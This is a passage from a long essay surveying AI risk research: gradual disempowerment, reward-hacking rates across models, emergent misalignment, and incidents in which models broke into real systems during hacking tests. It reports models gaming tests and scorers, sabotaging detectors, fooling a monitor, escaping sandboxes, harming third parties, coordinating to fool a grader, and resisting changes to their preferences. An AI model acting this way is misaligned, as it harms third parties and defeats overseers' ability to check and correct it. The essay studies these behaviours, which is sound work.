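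Dale and Saad admit that the standing of debunking arguments is "extremely controversial". Natural selection presumably shaped parents' love for their children, and few parents would give that up after learning where it came from. But even unsound debunking arguments could cause trouble, because an AI that has read human philosophy may find them convincing. Developers might teach it to reject prejudice against animals on the grounds that the prejudice grew out of tribal instincts. It might then reason that loyalty to friends and family has the same origin, and discard that too.

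Deleting the arguments from the training data probably wouldn't work. Their premises appear throughout a large body of text, and a capable system could reconstruct the arguments or look them up later. It could also apply the same reasoning to its own values, since it would know that people had selected them and that people often influence others by methods unrelated to the truth.

For these reasons, Dale and Saad would rather have AIs that change their values too rarely than too readily. They argue that a mistaken change could make almost any safe and powerful AI dangerous, while a correct change would not make a dangerous AI safe. They tentatively propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their toy example, developers adjust three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 to hold different moral theories, then show them made-up evidence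 that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. The copies vote on whether to kill a human, who is imaginary though they don't know it, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to block the killing.

If a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of the three members, and they judge it independently, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. But three copies of one model will tend to be persuaded by the same arguments. If they always were, the chance would stay at 10%, and the parliament would add no protection. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design and training data, which should help, although nearly all the data would still come from the same human culture. They also note that the proposal is a poor fit where doing nothing is dangerous, such as in combat or highway driving.

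### People lose influence when AI can replace them

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run its power stations would soon stop working. This is a good reason not to expect sudden extermination in the near future, though forecasters disagree about how long AI will need people. People also benefit because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, but machines that could do all human work would end this dependence as well as AI's.

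Kulveit, who criticised Pope's account of the human leap, has studied this second kind of dependence with five co-authors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. The argument goes as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
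2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they can't function without human labour and thought.
3. AI can replace the labour and thought, which would weaken people's deliberate influence too.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
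5. People who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend themselves in the others. Someone with no income, for example, can't fund a political campaign.
6. The loss could therefore spread to nearly everyone and become permanent.

The second step is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people. Firms have to offer wages that people will accept. Songs, religions and ideologies have needed human attention to survive, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. Governments need a good deal of consent, since officials can resign, taxpayers can stop earning and soldiers can refuse to shoot.

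AI could take over the work of companies, the production of culture and the running of government ministries without anyone wishing people harm. A manager who replaces her staff with AI may only be trying to keep up with a rival, and Hendrycks also worries about this kind of competition.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument to government. It argues that institutions would come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and would hand more decisions to AI. People would get out of practice at making them, until they could no longer challenge what the AI decided. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a similar danger in the workplace. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without AI, even if what the teams produced no longer reflected human values. A firm that noticed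 the problem could lose business by correcting it.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. In The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give the example of Saudi Arabia, where oil provides 75% of state revenue. A government funded by taxes on wages collects more when its people are healthy and well educated. An oil state doesn't get that return on a new school, so it has less financial reason to build one. Drago and Laine expect AI to put many more governments in this position, because most of their revenue would come from companies that make or use AI.

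Oil money alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

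Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in most Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, people with little economic leverage can still get a share of the wealth when their rulers fear an uprising. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down a revolt with autonomous drones.

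Norway is the best case for the objection that laws and voters can protect people. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* (2025) reports that democratic accountability there has remained remarkably high. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil, and it still gets most of its revenue from other sources. Its example shows that good institutions can survive large oil revenues, but leaves open what would happen if a state no longer needed its people for anything.

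Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. If AI wealth has the same effect, countries should set up protections before it arrives. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must pass a tax on AI while they still have some incentive to look after their citizens.

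### Owners and voters

Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, doubts that AI would gradually disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, he points out that people who no longer earn wages can still own companies and data centres. AI would earn money for its owners. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

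Davidson accepts that most people could lose out, since only a small fraction own much. He therefore expects power to end up with a few owners and officials. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about ownership in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created, and that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud fears that people could become the nominal owners of a huge machine economy they neither run nor understand, and that at some point nobody would respect their property rights. He admits he has no "slam-dunk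 story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

The example of the aristocrats is weaker than it looks, because shareholders in AI companies would own the equivalent of the factories, which the aristocrats, who owned farmland, did not. The example is a better guide to what could happen to everyone who owns a house and few shares.

Duvenaud expects a long and quite comfortable period first, in which most goods become cheap. The danger comes when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 1%. Their total income is then ten times higher, but if the price of land has risen a hundredfold, they can afford only a tenth as much land as before. They could have excellent medicine and entertainment and still be unable to pay for the farmland they need for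 food.

Voters might object long before that. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asks what would stop a politician from winning on a promise to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods. Duvenaud answers this sort of question by saying that politicians would make such promises but competition would prevent them from following through. He also thinks that if 30 or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest to survive.

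Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and his colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that have redirected earlier technologies. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they believe AI will do, so fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

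He is right that people are unlikely to lose control without resisting, though Duvenaud's account does include mass protest. But the resistance needs to come while people still have leverage. A strike, for example, would do little to a company that had already replaced the strikers.

### Would an honest AI warn people?

Davidson's other main objection is that well-aligned AI would help people notice that they were gradually losing control. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could ask truthful assistants where their policies would lead. If the answer was that the leaders themselves would lose everything, only dozens of people would have to agree to change course, and AI could help them negotiate. Because the process would be slow, people could also study it as it happened and respond better than they could today.

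This argument seems strong for presidents and chief executives but weaker for everybody else. Much AI will work for organisations, and an assistant that faithfully serves a company has no particular reason to warn the people the company no longer needs. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) also raises the question of whether societies that already struggle to agree on facts could recognise the problem and organise a response.

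Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, with big advantages for anyone who deployed slightly misaligned AI. Most customers would come to prefer AI that played down the danger, and companies would sell it to them. Some people would insist on honest AI, but others would take their warnings as an insult. The people who worried most would also start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy would shrink.

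Even for someone who does ask for advice, relying on it could have a cost. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets out a formal model of a person who consults an AI. Put simply, it measures the person's loss as

what they could have achieved without the AI − what they can now expect to achieve,

with both amounts judged by the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 10 alone and can now expect 7, the loss is 3. A benevolent adviser reduces the loss. But under the model's assumptions, a person who stops listening to the AI can secure less and less as its influence grows, even if their goals never change. Leaders who had relied on an honest AI for years might therefore be badly placed if a later version turned out to be less honest.

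### Whether this is still displacement

Russell's gorillas have only the future that humans allow. An AI that took power because it had learned to look down on less intelligent species would put people in the gorillas' position, whatever it had inherited from humans. A coup by people with loyal AI would not, because most people would lose control of their future to other humans, who might one day fall from power or change their minds.

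Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify because people could benefit from it for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still be numerous and prosperous. By this definition, a country that handed its hospitals to AI would not be disempowered if its voters could take them back.

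A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them, but other humans in the city make all the important decisions, and they care more about growth and security. The representatives can see where this is leading. If they fail to stop it, the monkeys will be displaced much as gorillas were, even though their representatives stayed loyal. People with loyal AI assistants could end up in the same position if other AI systems, or institutions run by AI, made the important decisions. If human owners could still change course, the result would be a concentration of power instead.

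*The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that slow drift and a single power-seeking AI can both leave people with formal authority but no real power, and concludes that the end state matters more than the route. That is right for judging whether people have been displaced, but preventing displacement requires knowing the route, because different routes need different safeguards. A tax on AI would not stop a coup, and a test for hidden loyalties would not help citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes.

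## How closely models follow what their developers train for

Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet, but their views also lead to different predictions about ordinary models. If training works like careful breeding, selecting against an unwanted behaviour should make it and related behaviours rarer. If models instead learn whatever happens to correlate with a high score, developers will remove the failures they look for but later find others they hadn't looked for.

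On either view, a model should improve on a test its developers trained it to pass, so the decline of a well-known fault is weak evidence for either. Better evidence comes from faults that nobody was measuring when the developers chose the training, and from situations unlike any the model has met before.

Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

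### Cheating rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched a public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

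| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All four companies pretrain a network on text and then train it further with rewards, so this shared method alone probably doesn't explain such different rates. A lot seems to depend on what each developer does, such as how carefully it checks its training tasks for loopholes. The US standards agency NIST also stresses that developers must design these tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

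Cheating rates also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more than its Gemini 4 models. Newer models seem to cheat less, although the difference between Google's models may partly reflect size, since Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models.

The spread could have other explanations. A more capable model can finish more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat. A model might also work out that it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it hard for developers to train their models on them, but a model could still recognize them as tests. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best few models means little, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is much too large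 to be due to chance.

Even at the best rate, an organisation that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks like these could expect it to cheat on about 8,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its own capability evaluations, as it describes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested on its cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

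### From cheating to sabotage

Anthropic published evidence in November 2025 that learning to cheat on programming tasks can lead a model to much worse behavior. Its researchers trained a pretrained model further on invented documents that described ways to cheat on such tasks. They then rewarded it for solving coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew had loopholes. One way to cheat was to make a program quit early with a signal that the grader counted as success.

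The model learned to cheat. The researchers dated the start of this to the first training step in which more than 2% of its attempts were successful hacks. Around then, its behaviour got worse on all six of their measures of misalignment, which ranged from questions about its goals to staged situations where it could frame a colleague or disrupt a monitor. For comparison, they trained a model on the same tasks while discouraging the hacks.

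The researchers also asked the cheating model to help write software for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Its detectors were on average 65% as effective as those from a normal model.

The researchers gave the model ordinary safety training, rewarding it for good answers in chat-like conversations. It then behaved well in similar conversations but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this pattern, in which a fault disappears in the situations graders check but persists in others.

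Changing the instructions worked much better. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on the task. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment on the other measures was 75–90% lower. This is probably because what a model learns from a reward depends on what it understands itself to be doing. Rewarding cheating that breaks the rules also strengthens a general willingness to break rules, whereas rewarding cheating that the instructions allow strengthens something closer to doing as asked. Similarly, a person can practise bluffing at poker without becoming dishonest elsewhere.

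The study is good evidence that models can learn something other than what their developers meant to reward. It also found that a line of text changed what the model learned from the same rewards, a kind of control that neither natural selection nor dog breeders have ever had. This works only because the model understands the line, which it learned to do from human writing.

It is uncertain how much misalignment the change of instructions removed. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide it, so that a model passes the usual tests and misbehaves only when certain details of its context trigger it. If inoculation prompting has this effect, part of the 75–90% improvement would reflect misalignment that the tests no longer detect.

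### Four break-ins

By the summer of 2026, Claude models had broken into real computer systems in four incidents, all during tests of their hacking ability. Each model was meant to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, an exercise called capture the flag. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access.

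Opus 4.7 failed to find the information in its practice target, searched more widely and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded that company's user records and changed some of them. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried repeatedly to abandon the task but couldn't, and then got into a stranger's machine. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site where programmers get code, and 15 systems installed it.

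Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now judged their conduct misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, which it calls recklessness.

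To check whether Mythos 5 meant what it wrote, researchers altered the evidence at points in the record of the incident and restarted the model from there. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence separately were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy carrying out the attack.

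Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It accepted that the company was real but assumed it had permission. When researchers restarted it partway through, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record of a long-established business barely changed this (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 almost never asked whether it had permission, so its training seems to have taught it to respect explicit prohibitions, as its developers would want, but not to check for them.

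Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models had a goal beyond the exercise, hid evidence or worked with other agents. (Its assessment does not cover the British test that Christiano described, in which an agent did hide evidence of its actions.) The four models' actions look more like the result of rewarding models for finishing tasks, with too little attention to how they finish them, than like the complex, alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, though the cause would have mattered little to the owners of the 15 systems.

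The biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's safeguards, an AI monitor that reviews records of model activity. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the written claims that everything was simulated. When those claims were removed, it flagged about half of them.

### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic then built two simulated versions of such situations and tested eight models in them. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. The other gave models ordinary technical tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models below are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

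| Model | Did something severely harmful | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox fell a great deal, apart from one large rise, but severe harm did not fall. Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. That is true, but Mythos 5 was such an outlier that almost any successor would look like progress, and both models did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6.

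The best evidence of improvement comes from a separate test of biased reasoning. Researchers ran each model through 12 scenarios, five times each, and a grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Opus 5's score fell from about 4.4 at the start of its reward training to 1.7 by the late stages.

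Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, so it was not selecting models for less of it. Biased reasoning also declined when Anthropic changed its training for other reasons. In a further experiment, more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on scenarios that the researchers had held back. The comparison with breeding predicts this, and it is harder to explain if models learn only what correlates with reward.

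All these test results warrant caution. An AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Whenever the newest models did something severely harmful, they had first stated, correctly, that the situation was fake. That makes the harm less worrying, but it doesn't show how they would act if they mistook a real situation for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did.

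Anthropic does not know why Mythos 5 was so much worse, though it suspects reward hacking. Its researchers found milder biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training attempts by recent models. The most common form in Mythos 5 was concluding that the tests would not check something, which made up 42% of its flagged cases.

A further experiment suggests that cheating in training can lead to serious attacks, and that developers get a safer model by closing the loopholes that allow it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 of them had been trading messages on an unapproved bulletin board about how to fool the test's scorer. When Anthropic simulated a simple version of the attack, none of its eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8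 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

Developers may find this harder as models improve. Anthropic warned in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reducing reward hacking becomes harder in more advanced models. Results from outside Anthropic are also mixed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised hostile actions more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions.

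About two months later, the closely related GPT-6.2 Astra ranked as the most honest model on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed a lot in between. A model's honesty on ordinary office and coding tasks may also be a poor predictor of what it will do in a hacking exercise. If so, no single ranking can show how well a company's training works.

### Counting good behaviour as well as bad

Carlsmith argues that if bad behaviour counts as evidence, good behaviour must count too, and his point also applies to these results. He thinks everyday use provides many examples of good behaviour in new situations, because the public makes a wider variety of requests than developers could include in training. By his standard, anyone who counts Mythos 5's attack as evidence against Anthropic's methods must also count Mythos 5.1, which never tried to leave the sandbox, as some evidence in their favour.

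The credit need not be equal. Take a test that a sound model passes 95% of the time and a flawed one passes 80% of the time. A failure is four times as likely from the flawed model (20% against 5%), so one failure multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4. A pass is only slightly more likely from the sound model:

0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

About eight passes cancel out one failure, since 1.19 to the eighth power is roughly 4. People who learn more from bad cases than from good ones may therefore be reasoning well, but learning nothing from the good ones is a mistake, at least on a test like this.

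The usual reply to Carlsmith is that no test gives a model a real chance to take control, so a model waiting for one would pass as often as a sound model. The ratio of their pass rates would then be 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and a thousand passes would not help us tell them apart. Staged opportunities help only if the model believes they are real, and Mythos 5 repeatedly described even the real internet as a simulation.

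I think the reply is right about a model that is hiding its aims. But by the same reasoning, the tests that models have failed are poor evidence of scheming, because a patient schemer would have passed them. Mythos 5's attack is instead evidence of recklessness. Anyone who expects hidden plans has to argue for them from theory or find them inside the models.

It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's case less well than one might expect. As Carlsmith reads their book, their main worry is that an AI that doesn't intend to deceive anyone will behave badly once its circumstances change enough. Good behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances is relevant to that worry, though less so the less those circumstances resemble a chance to seize power.

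Carlsmith thinks enough probing would reveal strange motives in a model that wasn't hiding them. Even before contraception existed, an examiner could have learned that early humans did not value reproduction for its own sake, for example by asking whether they would give up everything they enjoyed for more grandchildren. Carlsmith suggests that developers keep some of these tests out of training, since a model trained on a test may learn to pass it without changing in any other way.

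### Results that would change minds

People would have less reason to trust training if each fault came back soon after developers removed it, in a new form that did at least as much harm, or if severe misconduct rose with ability at several companies despite more alignment training. AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra is one case of a newer model doing worse. The most worrying sign would be a model that behaved well when it thought it was being tested and badly when it thought the situation was real. But in Anthropic's simulations, the newest models did severe harm only when they said the situation was fake.

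Pessimists should become more hopeful if faults that nobody is measuring keep declining over several more generations, as biased reasoning did, while the models become much more capable. Low rates on familiar tests should persuade them less. If a behaviour never appears in n independent runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. After 150 runs without the behaviour, the rate could still be 2%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million such runs, under conditions that match the ones people are worried about.

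Outside confirmation would also help, because most of the evidence of improvement comes from a company assessing its own products. METR, the evaluator that measured the speed-up in Anthropic's research, has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with wide access to records and staff. It would be more decisive to have a method that could read a model's motives from its internal workings and correctly predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic tried several ways of examining Mythos 5's internal workings, but they gave only weak evidence that what it wrote sometimes differed from its internal state.

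## What models take from human text in experiments

Models learned from human writing to understand the instructions that make inoculation prompting work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 help show whether models also absorb human values or faults from text, or only a human way of talking.

### Guessing what people want

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model reflects human preferences by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. Each story described a person's work, family, income and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work to calculate how much of one thing people would give up for another.

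Two respondents who read the same pair of lives made the same choice only about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, and the researchers estimate that it picked the life most people preferred in 86 to 92% of pairs. The value it put on a longer life was within 50% of the human figure. It can hardly have copied these answers, because the survey results weren't yet public.

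The researchers prompted the model to choose as a person would, so the study measures the model's knowledge of human preferences rather than its own preferences.

### Preferences that models report

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models what they themselves preferred. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model pick one. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

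P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root also comes to 1, the model picks the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time.

Scores cannot fit the choices of a model that answers at random, or one that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The scores fit larger models better, and the largest models gave circular answers less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their pretraining texts overlap. If so, models get preferences as well as knowledge from text, including preferences that no developer chose.

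A few of these preferences are disturbing. GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed, though most were also more averse to gaining power by force.

The ten-to-one figure sounds like a firm conviction, but the method can produce it from quite weak ones. The researchers fitted the score for saving N people from a country with a curve, a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the number of people from the lower-scoring country who count for as much as one person from the other is

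e^(difference in b ÷ a).

A difference of 2.3 gives an exchange rate of about ten when a = 1 and about three when a = 2. A lopsided exchange rate can therefore mean that nationality has a large effect on a model's choices, or that numbers have little effect on them.

The wording of the question also affects the results. A critic who reran the experiment noticed that the model was never told that choosing one group meant the other would die. When he added this, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. One of the original researchers replied that the wording was deliberate, because they wanted models to compare two pieces of news about the world. He agreed that a model has no single set of scores for all contexts, and said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one.

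These preferences may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict about 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary contest. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one it ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. A panel of AI judges, who didn't know which outcome each entry was for, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance.

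The models had room to improve. When the prompt simply urged them to do well, the judges preferred the result about 77% of the time. Telling a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, and models did slightly worse work for plainly harmful causes.

This result doesn't make the models' preferences meaningless, since people might also write no better for a charity they like than for one they don't. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models quietly work towards the world they rank highest, because an instruction to try harder affected their work far more than the prospect of a preferred outcome.

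### A character already in the text

Other experiments change a model's behaviour by training it on a narrow task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which later appeared in Nature, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

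Two comparisons narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had wanted for teaching. In the second case, the code was still flawed, but the assistant had an innocent reason to write it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who secretly inserts security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more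 malicious in general.

On a strict version of this view, training works like updating a probability. Suppose the network starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a decent one to write a given piece of insecure code. One example raises the probability to about 9%, two to about 50%, and three to about 91%. But if the user asked for insecure code, a decent character would be just as likely to write it, so the examples would not change the probability. The theory explains inoculation prompting in the same way.

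The strict version predicts too large an effect. It implies that 6,000 examples should leave no doubt, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to about four in five of the selected questions. Some of the probability may have gone to characters who write bad code but are otherwise harmless, or training may only loosely resemble this kind of updating. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

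*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours another explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. If so, training on insecure code meant for teaching might be expected to erode it too, but that training did not produce the same misalignment. Anthropic's reward-hacking study is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because its researchers started from a pretrained model, which had little safety training to erode.

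More direct evidence supports the theory about characters. Marks and colleagues describe a study that found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after training of this kind. Researchers made the model misbehave more by artificially strengthening the pattern, and less by weakening it. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. So the training seems to have strengthened a kind of villainous character that the model had already learned from human text.

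Some of the traits that models take from human text are harmless. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would train an assistant to make that offer, which would be natural from a human shopkeeper.

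Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has alien aims and uses the Assistant as a mask, which resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about actors. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. In between, a network might have a crude mechanism for switching between characters. If developers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character a user found hardest to leave, even though none of the characters aimed to keep users engaged.

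In one suggestive experiment, researchers wrote a user message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and one it disliked if the coin landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained network behind it showed no such bias across many versions of the test. Post-training had evidently given the network preferences that affected its output even when it was writing the user's words. A neutral simulator should not have such preferences. But they were the Assistant's preferences, so the test does not support the idea of a hidden character with different plans.

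Evidence from inside networks may be biased in the theory's favour, because researchers may find it easier to recognise patterns left over from pretraining than new ones. Models also make mistakes that no human character would, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the simulator, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic can't write a convincing accountant. That is plausible, but the same explanation can reconcile the theory with almost any odd behaviour.

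### What models read about AI

If a model's character comes from its training text, what people write about AI should affect it, and much of that writing is about machines that turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus many extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

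The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The extra documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers kept situations like the rest out of the documents to test whether the effect would spread to them.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
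|---|---|---|
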